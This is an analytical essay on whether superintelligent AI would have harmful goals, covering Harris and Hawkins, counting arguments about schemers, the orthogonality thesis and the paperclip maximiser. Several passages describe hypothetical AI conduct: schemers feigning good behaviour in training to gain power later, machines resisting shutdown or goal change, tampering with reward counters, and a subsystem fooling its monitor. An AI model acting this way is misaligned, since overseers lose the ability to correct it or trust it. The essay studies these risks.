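Suppose there are a million possible goals and ten acceptable ones. If all are equally likely, the chance of an acceptable goal is one in 100,000. But if the engineers' methods make each acceptable goal 100,000 times as likely as each unacceptable one, the chance is about a half. The number of goals of each kind is the same in both cases, so we can't judge how worried to be from those numbers alone.

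Hawkins's reply, as Datadoodle quotes it, is roughly that engineers don't choose at random. He compared an intelligent machine to a smart computer and told Harris that people could put bad things into computers, "just like we could make bad cars. But we don't do that." The comparison works up to a point. Most ways of bolting car parts together would produce something useless, but factories still build working cars, although they sometimes make bad ones and recall them. However, car makers choose each part and know what it is for, while people who train a neural network choose the training process and the data but don't specify what the network learns.

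Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more technical version of this reply in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They mainly criticized an argument that Joe Carlsmith had examined in *Scheming AIs* (2023) about "schemers", systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. According to this argument, many different long-term goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while relatively few goals would make it behave well sincerely, so a system that does well in training is probably a schemer.

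Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new. For any set of training examples, vastly more functions fit the examples and get everything else wrong than fit the examples and get new cases right. However, neural networks often do well on new cases, because training favours some functions over others. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat all the goals compatible with training as equally likely.

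Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training searches over settings of a network's internal weights, and many more settings produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise. A critic of Belrose and Pope would still have to show that unwanted goals are simple enough to take up a large share of the settings. Carlsmith relies on a vaguer version of the argument. He thinks that if many kinds of schemer would do well in training, we should take scheming seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids them, but he doesn't think the numbers alone make scheming likely.

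The success of neural networks on new cases also offers only limited reassurance, because researchers usually measure it on cases that resemble the training data. In the *Making Sense* episode *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), Harris spoke with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk. Soares worried about a system whose aims roughly match its makers' during training but diverge in other settings. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour the acceptable one. Something else about training might favour it, and Belrose and Pope are right that counting possible goals doesn't settle whether it would.

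So Harris's claim is a reason to want evidence about how training determines a machine's goals, but a weak reason to expect disaster. It also assumes that the machine has goals. Hawkins could say that the claim doesn't apply to a pure model, which has none, but it does apply to the working machines he describes, such as the builders on Mars.

### One chance with a faster mind

In Harris's view, engineers would have to get an autonomous superintelligence right the first time. He compared such a machine to a stranger who thinks a million times faster than we do. He had already made much of this argument in a June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He assumed there that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence.

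The pace of improvement hardly matters to this argument, because continued progress at any rate gets there eventually. Harris based the figure of a million on the speed of electronic circuits compared with biochemical ones. At that speed, a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do a million weeks of intellectual work, or roughly 20,000 years, in one week. He asked how anyone could understand such a mind, let alone constrain it. A six-month lead over a competitor would amount to 500,000 years of work, so even a rumour of a breakthrough might start a war.

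The figure is a rough upper bound, since how fast a machine thinks depends on how many steps each thought takes as well as on how fast its circuits switch. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up every kind of work, since a machine that designs a drug in a second still has to wait to see whether patients recover. These are reasons to doubt the figure, but even a mind that thought only a thousand times faster than its overseers would be very hard to supervise.

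More important for the debate with Hawkins, Harris's three assumptions are only about the machine's ability. To argue that its goals could be dangerous, he compared our treatment of ants. People don't hate ants and sometimes step around them, but they will destroy an anthill to put up a building. He said that even a slight divergence between a very competent machine's goals and ours could destroy us. The comparison works only if the machine has something it wants to build. Comparing the machine to a stranger likewise assumes that it has plans of its own. Hawkins can accept everything Harris says about speed and answer that a world model, like a map, has no goals of its own, however fast it runs.

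Hawkins did answer roughly like this, and he also objected that Harris was relying on intuition. When Fridman asked Hawkins for his intuition about the risk, Hawkins said that Harris had used the same word, and that he had stopped Harris there because it went to the heart of the problem. Hawkins said he was talking about something he was building and understood "completely or at least well enough" to know what it would do.

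Hawkins has a point about the stranger, which is an analogy and not a mechanism. If someone knows that a device has no part that could produce a certain behaviour, other people's unease about the device is a weak argument. But his own understanding is less complete than this reply suggests. Later in the same interview, Fridman asked how his ideas might look wrong in a hundred years, and Hawkins said he worried about this all the time. He said that columns might vote differently from how he describes, and that each might hold only part of a model of a coffee cup, not the whole model he had described earlier. He was confident that the brain is a distributed modelling system but less sure of the details. These doubts are reasonable, but they weaken his claim that he isn't guessing.

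Someone can also understand how a system learns without knowing what it will learn. Fridman gave the example of Twitter's early recommendation algorithm. An engineer could understand exactly how it worked and still have no idea how it would affect society once millions of people used it. Hawkins replied by comparing intelligent machines to computers, which people can use in unforeseen ways but which cannot add a register to themselves. The comparison more or less covers the Twitter example, but not a machine that learns almost everything it knows.

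Hawkins has the best grounds for confidence about the modelling system on its own, where Harris's objections are weakest. When they spoke, nobody had built the complete machine, with a body, goals and safeguards, so Hawkins, like Harris, was predicting how it would behave. He can't infer from his knowledge of cortical columns how a very capable planner would pursue the goals people gave it.

The claim about having one chance is also conditional, since Harris applied it in the TED talk to a superintelligent system that can change itself. Engineers get many tries with a system that is too weak to resist them, and Hawkins told Fridman that people can change the design if the machines do something unwanted. Harris must also assume that at some point a machine will be able and inclined to prevent such changes. In a conversation with Yudkowsky that MIRI published in 2018, he gave the example of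 a machine with the goal of curing Alzheimer's disease. Switching it off would stop it from finding the cure, so engineers would need to build in a willingness to be switched off. If he is right, giving a machine a good goal is not enough to ensure that people get a second chance.

### What Harris has said since

Harris's worries have not changed much as the technology has developed. In the 2025 episode with Yudkowsky and Soares, he described the aim of alignment as a superintelligence that is always corrigible, keeps trying to increase human flourishing, and never forms interests of its own that conflict with our well-being. Yudkowsky told him that this mixed up several aims: building a machine that does what its operators order, one that governs benevolently without taking orders, or one that enjoys its own life and is a good neighbour to everyone else. Harris said he wasn't sure he would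 sign up for the last.

He also told them he was surprised that companies seemed to release a system as soon as it was plausibly useful. For years, people who worried about superintelligence had imagined a laboratory keeping its best system disconnected from the outside world and agonising over whether to let it out. Releasing systems early gives engineers many chances to find mistakes while the systems are still fairly weak, which ought to reduce the pressure to be right the first time. It also makes it less likely that anyone will stop to check a powerful system before releasing it.

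In April 2026 Sam Harris spoke to Tristan Harris (no relation), a technology ethicist, on the Making Sense episode *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026). According to the transcript by The Singju Post (2026), Sam Harris said he still had "no theory of mind" for people who aren't worried about anything to do with AI, from lost jobs to alignment. He feared that we would end up negotiating with something more powerful than we are, unable to take the power back. He was also puzzled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had become alarmed only when progress sped up. He called Hinton's reasons for changing his mind a non sequitur, the same term he had used in 2016 for dismissing the danger because it was decades away.

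Hawkins doesn't really belong among the people Harris finds baffling, because he grants that AI is dangerous and has a definite reason for his optimism. His reason differs from those of two other guests, whose reassurances Harris described to Yudkowsky in 2018. The physicist David Deutsch expected intelligent machines to be our cultural descendants and to inherit our values, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson said he would unplug a troublesome machine or shoot it. Hawkins's optimism depends on machines having no motive to cause trouble, so it doesn't require them to inherit our values or be easy to disable.

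Harris and Hawkins both object to at least one proposed solution, which is to connect AI directly to human brains so that people would act as the machine's limbic system, the part of the brain traditionally associated with emotion. In the terms of the previous sections, a human would supply the evaluator and the machine would supply the model. Harris argued in his TED talk that building a superintelligence alone is probably easier than building one and also completing the neuroscience needed to join it to a brain, and that companies in a race will do the easier thing first. Hawkins told Fridman that a real merger would require understanding the signals of billions of neurons, and that nobody was getting closer to this.

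### Moral truth and indifferent machines

Another of Harris's well-known views seems to conflict with his fears about AI. In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), he argues that moral questions have right and wrong answers, which depend on facts about the well-being of conscious creatures, and that science can help to discover them. Van der Merwe (2025), in *15 years on*, quotes him accepting the label "moral realism" for this view, and adds that most professional philosophers have dismissed his ethics. If moral truths can be discovered, a superintelligence should be better at discovering them than we are, which raises the question of why Harris doesn't expect it to be good.

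Harris came closest to answering this in the conversation *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (MIRI, 2018). He said he thinks the distinction between "is" and "ought" is ultimately specious. To him, moral questions are about what happens to all the minds an action affects. But he granted that a system could have goals so strange that making it more intelligent would never give it values we would recognise as good.

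Yudkowsky supplied the missing step in the argument, that facts don't motivate by themselves. A machine could know everything about what is good and still make paperclips, because it is built to respond to answers about paperclips, as Harris is built to respond to answers about well-being. Harris replied "Exactly" and said he could well imagine such minds. On this view, moral truths are still as objective as truths about geology.

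That removes the contradiction but creates a problem for Harris's ethics. If someone needs to care about well-being before facts about it can motivate them, then science can show how to promote well-being without giving an indifferent person or machine a reason to do so. Harris might answer that such a person is mistaken about what matters, as someone can be mistaken about biology, but a machine could make that mistake and still work perfectly well.

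Harris told Yudkowsky that he suspects intelligence and values are connected, and that when it comes to human well-being, greater intelligence does converge with other qualities we value. But he thought the two could stay separate for a very long time, and he knew of no law of nature that would stop an intelligent system from covering the world in paperclips. Some moral realists think he concedes too much, since they hold that a sufficiently rational mind would be motivated by the moral truths it discovered.

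## The orthogonality thesis and the case against it

Bostrom framed the orthogonality thesis so that it would not depend on who is right about moral truth. He treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph and claims that a possible mind could sit almost anywhere on it, so "more or less any final goal" could in principle go with "more or less any level of intelligence". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which covers the planner as well as the world model.

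The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. Some goals undermine themselves, since a highly intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's former Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as proving a theorem that a smarter version of itself could not prove. He also excludes goals that are too cumbersome to use, since an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly act on it. Impossible goals are not exceptions, because a machine could spend its life trying to refute a basic law of logic even though it would fail.

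None of these exceptions concerns morality. Counting the grains of sand on a beach is a simple goal that doesn't undermine itself, so the thesis allows for a superintelligence with no other goal. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

### Four strengths of the claim

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. Here they are for a superintelligence with a pointless or harmful final goal:

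| Version | Claim |
| --- | --- |
| Logical possibility | The idea of such a mind involves no contradiction |
| Physical possibility | Such a mind could exist in our universe |
| Equal ease | It is no harder to build than one with another goal, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself |
| Likelihood | The methods engineers actually use are likely to produce it |

Bostrom defends logical possibility and adds in a footnote that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. Armstrong argues for physical possibility and, more tentatively, that people could build such machines. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, also defends a strong form that amounts to equal ease, in which an agent is as tractable as its goal. The researcher Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), restates this in terms of program length. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something,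 then an agent with intelligence $I$ and goal $G$ should satisfy

$$K(I, G) \approx K(I) + K(G) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. Human values could still be hard to install on this view, because $K(G)$ might be very large for them. But they would be no harder to combine with intelligence than any other goal of the same complexity.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the thesis as a claim about what is possible, then talk as if they had shown what is likely. In an informal poll for the essay, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. These samples are tiny, but the criticism is fair. Showing that a mind could exist tells us almost nothing about how often engineers would produce it. Intelligence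 and decent motives might go together in practice, for example because nearly all developers want machines that people can live with, or because a machine might need some genuine social feeling to understand social behaviour well. The counting argument is an attempt to get from possibility to likelihood, and it too needs evidence about training.

Harris's warning that nothing guarantees good goals requires only that intelligent minds with bad goals are physically possible and that people could build one, deliberately or not. It doesn't require all goals to be equally easy to give an AI, because a goal that would be very hard to install on purpose might still arise by accident. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis in this modest way, to argue that nobody should be extremely confident about a very capable agent's goals before deploying it. Harris needs much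 more to support his suggestion that a small mistake would probably be fatal, because that is a claim about likelihood.

Hawkins also needs it to be physically possible to build a brilliant machine with no wish to dominate anyone. To reassure people about the machines they will actually build, he must show that engineers' methods are likely to produce harmless goals, which doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis. Equal ease would help him somewhat, because it would make a docile machine no harder to build than a domineering one of similar complexity, but it would also make a machine with a disastrous goal no harder to build.

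### Hume and the thin notion of intelligence

The philosophical argument for the thesis goes back to David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He thought beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes the house is on fire will run outside only if they also want to avoid getting burned. Yudkowsky applied this idea to machines when he told Harris that facts don't motivate by themselves.

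Hume also noticed that writers on morality tend to slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. In Yudkowsky's example, we can see that the sun is out and infer that it will be warm outside, but to conclude that we ought to go out, we also need a premise such as "being warm is better than being cold."

Yudkowsky needs only the claim that some questions are purely factual, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce or which plan would produce the most. This is a more modest claim than Hume's full theory. An engineer could in principle build a machine that answers such questions and carries out the plan that would produce the most paperclips, and the machine would never have to judge that paperclips are good. It would be the planner from the river and tigers example with a different evaluator.

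Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom offers several ways for the thesis to survive without it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them. A system could also be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires. These are only possibilities, and the first is incomplete because an overwhelming desire might weaken as its owner becomes more intelligent. For example, a treatment that made an addict much more intelligent could well affect the craving too.

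Bostrom's more important move is to define intelligence narrowly, as skill at achieving goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning. Likewise, a machine with an absurd goal could fall short of some ideal of full rationality and be no less skilled at achieving that goal.

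One could object, with some justification, that Bostrom defines intelligence in a way that makes the thesis true. But the skill he picks out is the one that would make a machine powerful. Yudkowsky remarks that if a machine can build Dyson spheres, structures that enclose a star to capture its energy, it makes no practical difference whether it fits our definitions of intelligence.

### Armstrong's three steps

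Armstrong tries to get from abstract possibility to machines that people could build. He begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter devised. In the notation of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, it is the policy with the highest possible score:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The formula doesn't specify what the reward is for, so it could be for curing diseases or counting sand, and AIXI would pursue either as well as any agent could.

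This is good evidence for logical possibility, but it doesn't show that such a mind could exist. No computer can run AIXI, and the computable approximations need enormous computing power. AIXI also pursues the reward signal itself rather than whatever the signal is supposed to measure. If it received reward for each paperclip, it would presumably tamper with the counter when that produced more reward than making paperclips. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) notes that agents of this type cannot revise their reward functions. AIXI therefore can't show whether a mind that could reconsider a strange goal would keep it.

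To argue for physical possibility, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like designer with impossible resources to design an agent that could run in our universe and would pursue some goal $G$. If the designer can succeed, then a capable real-world agent with goal $G$ can exist. Someone who denies that such an agent can exist has to hold that the designer would fail, and so would a human society that devoted a million years to the problem. The society needn't like the goal, because a credible threat could motivate it. For most goals, it seems very unlikely that both would fail.

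Armstrong next considers machines of roughly human ability. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and if engineers could copy a particular brain in software, the copy would have that person's goals. People's instrumental goals vary even more. Many people would do almost anything at gunpoint, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong suggests building the same kind of threat into a program, in which a simple component measures progress towards $G$ and threatens to erase the rest if there is too little. This design is rather contrived, and the threatened part would have every reason to fool the component monitoring it, but it widens the range of goals that a human-level system could serve.

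The last step, to superhuman machines, is the hardest. Armstrong mainly argues against convergence, the view that every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a small set of goals. If convergence were true, designers could not make a superintelligence keep a goal outside that set, even if they knew its goal might change and did all they could to prevent it. He also considers an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately predicts what would happen when asked. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a human-level AI with goal $G$. The AI queries the oracle about the consequences of each option and picks the option that best serves $G$. Together, the two systems would form a superintelligence with goal $G$.

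This oracle is roughly Hawkins's map. If he is right that a world model can be neutral, then anyone with a very good one could attach any evaluator they liked to it. His premise therefore supports the orthogonality thesis, which others use to warn about AI.

Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build, and he admits that his arguments work less well against the view that some large categories of goals are out of reach. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* adds that convergence is an unnecessarily strong position to argue against, since the goals of superintelligent machines might be strongly correlated, as human goals are, without all falling into a small set.

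### Whether moral knowledge would motivate a machine

Immanuel Kant disagreed with Hume. As Müller and Cannon summarise him, Kant held that more rational beings have better insight into what is moral and more motivation to do it. If Kant was right, a superintelligence that started with a monstrous goal might come to reject that goal by reasoning.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this hope the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it combines several contested doctrines. There must be an objectively true morality ($R$), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it ($C$), and knowing it must compel such an agent to act on it ($M$). The probability that all of them hold is

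$$P(R)\,P(C \mid R)\,P(M \mid R, C)$$

Someone who gave the three doctrines probabilities of 60%, 70% and 30% would give the Tall Order a probability of about 13%. Someone who gave each doctrine 90% would get 73%, leaving a 27% chance that at least one is false. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order, but he thinks we should give it some weight and that it therefore lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

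Moral internalism, the doctrine about motivation, probably matters most here. According to Yudkowsky, most self-described moral internalists hold a fairly weak view, roughly that when I call an action right, I am partly claiming that it motivates me. This view does not constrain a machine that can discuss morality but never sincerely calls anything right. Refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that moral truths motivate anything that understands them.

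A defender of this stronger view can say that a machine unmoved by morality hasn't truly understood it. That may be true, but the machine might still predict very accurately what people will say and do about right and wrong, and Bostrom allows for a superintelligence that lacks whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. To pose a real problem for the thesis, the objector needs to show that lacking this understanding would make the machine worse at something, such as predicting people or making plans. Whether it would is partly an empirical question.

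Even a machine that obeyed the true morality might not be safe for us. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström recalls that Bostrom proposed a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe would be used for this purpose and people would keep the Milky Way.

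### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis on a suitable reading. They object to its role in the standard argument for existential risk, which they reconstruct as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

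They think the premise about control concerns general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities at a higher level, while the premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon also think that sticking to one meaning of intelligence can't repair the argument. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do so too. A purely instrumental system, on the other hand, might never become dangerous. A chess program can play far better than any human without having any information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller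 and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this could not also consider whether winning matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent Go program. Theorists of AI risk readily suppose that it would think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that it would conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. This distinction seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

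Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts, but that considering a claim is different from accepting it. A more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Whether it accepts that keeping a promise is "better" depends on what "better" means. If it means winning more games of Go, the claim is false whenever the promise has no effect on the score. If it means breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments, the machine could accept the claim but have no reason to act on it. So the line is not arbitrary, because robbing the bank would help the program win.

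This seems to answer the charge of equivocation. Instrumental intelligence, if broad enough, includes the ability to look beyond the immediate task and think about one's own goals. It doesn't include an independent standard for judging those goals, and general intelligence would include one only if something like the Tall Order were true. The disagreement also matters less in practice than it might appear, because Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could cause very serious damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

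### Second thoughts about a goal

People sometimes give up goals after thinking about them, and a person brought up to care only about counting sand would probably wonder why. It seems odd that a superintelligence would be less reflective.

Yudkowsky's standard answer uses the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. If offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, Gandhi would refuse it, because he can foresee that taking it would lead to murders. Similarly, a machine evaluating a new goal will normally judge it by its present goal, and the new goal will nearly always score worse. Bostrom counts this resistance to changing goals among the instrumental goals that many different agents would share.

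There are exceptions, in which an agent's existing goal gives it a reason to change that goal. A machine may gain by coming to value keeping its word for its own sake if other agents can inspect its goals and won't trade with it otherwise. Bostrom also mentions agents that already want to become more compassionate, and agents that could save memory by deleting a part of their goal that hardly ever matters.

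Bostrom and Häggström both suggest that human goals drift because people don't know exactly what their final goals are. Häggström goes further and treats our flexibility as a symptom of confusion. This is a little uncharitable, because someone who gives up on revenge after years of thought may have worked out what mattered to them all along. A machine with goals as vague and conflicting as ours might do the same. The Gandhi argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a machine with a definite goal to judge by.

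Häggström concedes a related weakness. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a machine that maximises paperclips couldn't see that some other goal was worthier and switch to it. He answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

If they are not possible, that isn't necessarily good news. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals can survive reflection in powerful systems, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them.

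### Obliqueness

Taylor rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the "diagonal" view, in which final goals converge to a single point on the graph of minds as intelligence increases. Taylor proposes that the relationship is oblique, meaning that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but does not lead all agents to the same ones.

Taylor argues that how consistent an agent's values are depends partly on how intelligent it is. The planner's formula assumes an agent with precise probabilities and consistent preferences, and calculating with these is far beyond a simple mind in a complicated world. A very intelligent agent would have a reason to become consistent. If it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back where it started, with less money.

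Another argument is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal both an agent's beliefs and its values. An animal that puts the chance of a tiger attack at 10% and counts an attack as 500 lost minutes will avoid the field just as firmly as one that puts it at 5% and counts an attack as 1,000, since the expected loss from an attack is the same 50 minutes ($0.10 \times 500 = 0.05 \times 1000 = 50$). Taylor infers that if intelligence affects beliefs, it probably affects values too. This argument is weaker, as Taylor acknowledges. A possible reply is that the two animals will behave differently once they learn more about tigers, because evidence should change the probability but not the penalty.

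Taylor doubts that real minds divide so neatly into a part that changes with evidence and a part that doesn't. Values might behave like some of the probabilities in logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it reasons. When a statement can't be proved or disproved, nothing forces its probability towards a particular answer, but the algorithm still adjusts that probability to fit its other beliefs.

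*Orthogonality is expensive* makes a practical version of the point about systems that learn by reinforcement without a separate planner. What such a system learns depends on its reward, and behaviour that works well for one reward may be useless for another. A system with a separate model, planner and evaluator could change goals more easily, but planning afresh at each step takes a great deal of computing power. Engineers therefore often choose designs in which the goal and the skill are hard to separate, which makes it harder to change the goal of a finished system. This doesn't show that some goals are harder than others to train from the start, so it doesn't refute the claim that all goals are equally easy to train.

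Taylor's very rough guess is that the relationship is only three degrees away from diagonal, though Taylor adds that it is unclear what the number measures. The researcher Wei Dai replied that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligent machines can end up with different values and only some of those values match ours. That seems right, so Harris's basic warning would still hold if obliqueness were true. Obliqueness would be a bigger problem for Hawkins, who relies on a clean division between what a machine knows and what it wants.

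### Values that come with intelligence

Francis Heylighen (2026) makes a different case against the division in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival. An animal's eyes pick out food, danger and places to go, rather than producing a neutral description of a scene. A bitter taste is unpleasant and also predicts that the food may be poisonous.

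Values therefore act as filters that tell an animal what is relevant. Heylighen thinks that any real-world intelligence needs such filters because it could never examine all its options. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

sequences to consider, more than the number of particles in the universe. He concludes that a machine which separated its intelligence from its values and judged everything by one overriding goal would be overwhelmed. Language models avoid this, in his view, because they absorb people's sense of what is relevant from human writing, and absorb human ethics along with it.

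Even if Heylighen is right that intelligence always comes with values, those values need not be good. The filters that make a fox good at noticing hares don't benefit the hares, and Heylighen himself says natural selection promotes selfishness. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with every mind needing some values, because it is only the claim that intelligence doesn't determine which ones.

Heylighen's argument from chess also seems to rule out programs that already exist. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, plays far better than any human, and its only goal is to win. It doesn't examine $10^{88}$ sequences, because it has learned which moves are worth considering. A machine that wanted only paperclips could presumably learn what was relevant to making them. Heylighen could answer that a chessboard is a closed world and that nobody can list everything that might go wrong in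 an open one. That is true, but people build factories without such a list. The machine would only have to deal with the main obstacles better than its opponents did.

Heylighen's argument about likelihood is stronger. He says that a language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. This is probably right for such a request, and evidence from trained models can help show how far it generalises. But Heylighen also describes how reinforcement learning can lead systems to exploit loopholes in their rewards, so his reassurance is weaker for systems that learn mainly from reward than for those that mostly imitate human writing.

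Heylighen and Hawkins agree that the desire to dominate comes from natural selection and that machines lack it. They disagree about why machines would behave well. Heylighen expects machines to acquire values along with knowledge, while Hawkins expects them to have knowledge without values.

### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, is a superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips. This thought experiment, which is not a forecast, is useful because the aim is so obviously not worth having. Let the evaluator be $U(s') = n(s')$, the number of paperclips in the outcome.

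An intelligent machine need not be any worse at pursuing a goal because the goal is pointless. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that aliens credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty with the task. We would study metallurgy, raise money and keep ourselves fed. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions.

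As the machine learns more about steel, energy and markets, its plans change, but it still tries to increase the same number. Learning what people value helps it predict when they will cooperate and when they will try to stop it. It may also find out that its designers wanted only a reasonable supply of stationery and made a mistake when they wrote the evaluator. To us this looks like an excellent reason to stop, but it would affect the machine's aim only if the evaluator gave some weight to what the designers had meant.

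Suppose it then asks whether paperclips are worth making. It needs some way to compare its present goal with an alternative, such as preserving ecosystems, and the only measure it has is the expected number of paperclips:

$$E[n \mid \text{keep the goal}] \quad \text{against} \quad E[n \mid \text{switch}]$$

A paperclip maximiser will usually produce more paperclips by keeping its goal, but Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine, which can read the maximiser's code and whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures it. If the maximiser refuses to adopt that goal, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. On standard theories of rational choice, the maximiser should rewrite its own goal. Knowledge of the threat would then have changed a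 final goal, but only because the change produces more paperclips.

Discovering moral truths would change an AI's goals if those truths motivate every mind that understands them. Otherwise, a true theory of ethics would only add to what the AI knows about the world, without changing its goals, even if the AI were certain of it.

Greater understanding could also affect the machine's goal when it revises its basic picture of reality. "Paperclip" is a concept for creatures of our size who use paper, and Taylor argues that it becomes less natural as a mind's understanding of physics improves. The original goal may not determine whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold a sheet of paper or lasts for a billionth of a second. The machine could try to preserve the old meaning as faithfully as possible, but Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for doing this, and two machines that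 started with the same goal might come to interpret it differently.

Learning more could therefore change what the machine pursues at this step, even if no moral truth motivates it. But the change would come from an ambiguity about what counts as a paperclip, and nothing about that ambiguity favours human welfare. If tiny clips count, for example, the machine can make more of them from the same steel, and it would still have a use for every atom it could get.

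## Whether understanding human values leads to holding them

A paperclip maximiser that turned people into paperclips would know that nobody had wanted this, and many people find it hard to believe that it would do so anyway. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore developed this doubt into an argument by imagining a machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. If the machine couldn't tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip, he argued, it would also misunderstand countless other subtle facts, and so would never have become powerful.

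Part of this is right. To outwit people, a machine has to predict what they will do, which depends on what they care about. Crude mistakes about human wishes would lead to bad predictions, so further learning would tend to correct those mistakes. Learning also avoids the need to write human values down, which nobody knows how to do. Heylighen gives the example of someone choosing a product, who may consider price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability without being able to say how much each one counts. People are not even aware of many of the values they use, so they could hardly program them into a machine.

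But Loosemore's machine could also know the difference between pleasure and a dopamine drip and choose the drip anyway. The argument rules that out only if a machine with accurate information about values would also act on that information.

### The coffee robot and the baby

Some of Hawkins's followers discussed this step with Byrnes on Numenta's online forum. One participant argued that a robot that stumbles over the baby while fetching coffee is not generally intelligent. On this view the model is the intelligence, and a generally intelligent machine should be able to fix a leaking tap without being told which tap. To buy the parts, it would need to know about credit cards, queues, washer sizes and how to ask a stranger politely for directions. The participant thought a machine that knew this much would reconsider any harmful steps in its plans. The participant also expected it to have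 many temporary goals at once and never a single overriding one.

Byrnes agreed that a machine without a broad model would be less powerful, and therefore less dangerous. But he pointed out that a broad model is useful for pursuing almost any single goal. Someone who wanted only to understand the brain and build intelligent machines might still learn about venture capital, management and nutrition. He suspected that the participant's "temporary goals" were what he would call subgoals.

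Suppose the robot's evaluator counts only the minutes until the coffee arrives. Going through the hall takes one minute and has a 30% chance of knocking over a crawling baby, while going around it takes two minutes. The robot's model correctly predicts that a hurt baby will cry, and that parents who hear it will rush in and delay the coffee by ten minutes.

| Situation | Expected cost of the hall | Expected cost of the way round | Choice |
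| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents can hear | 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 | 2 | Way round |
| Nobody can hear | 1 | 2 | Hall |
| Nobody can hear, but the evaluator counts an injury as 1,000 minutes | 1 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 301 | 2 | Way round |

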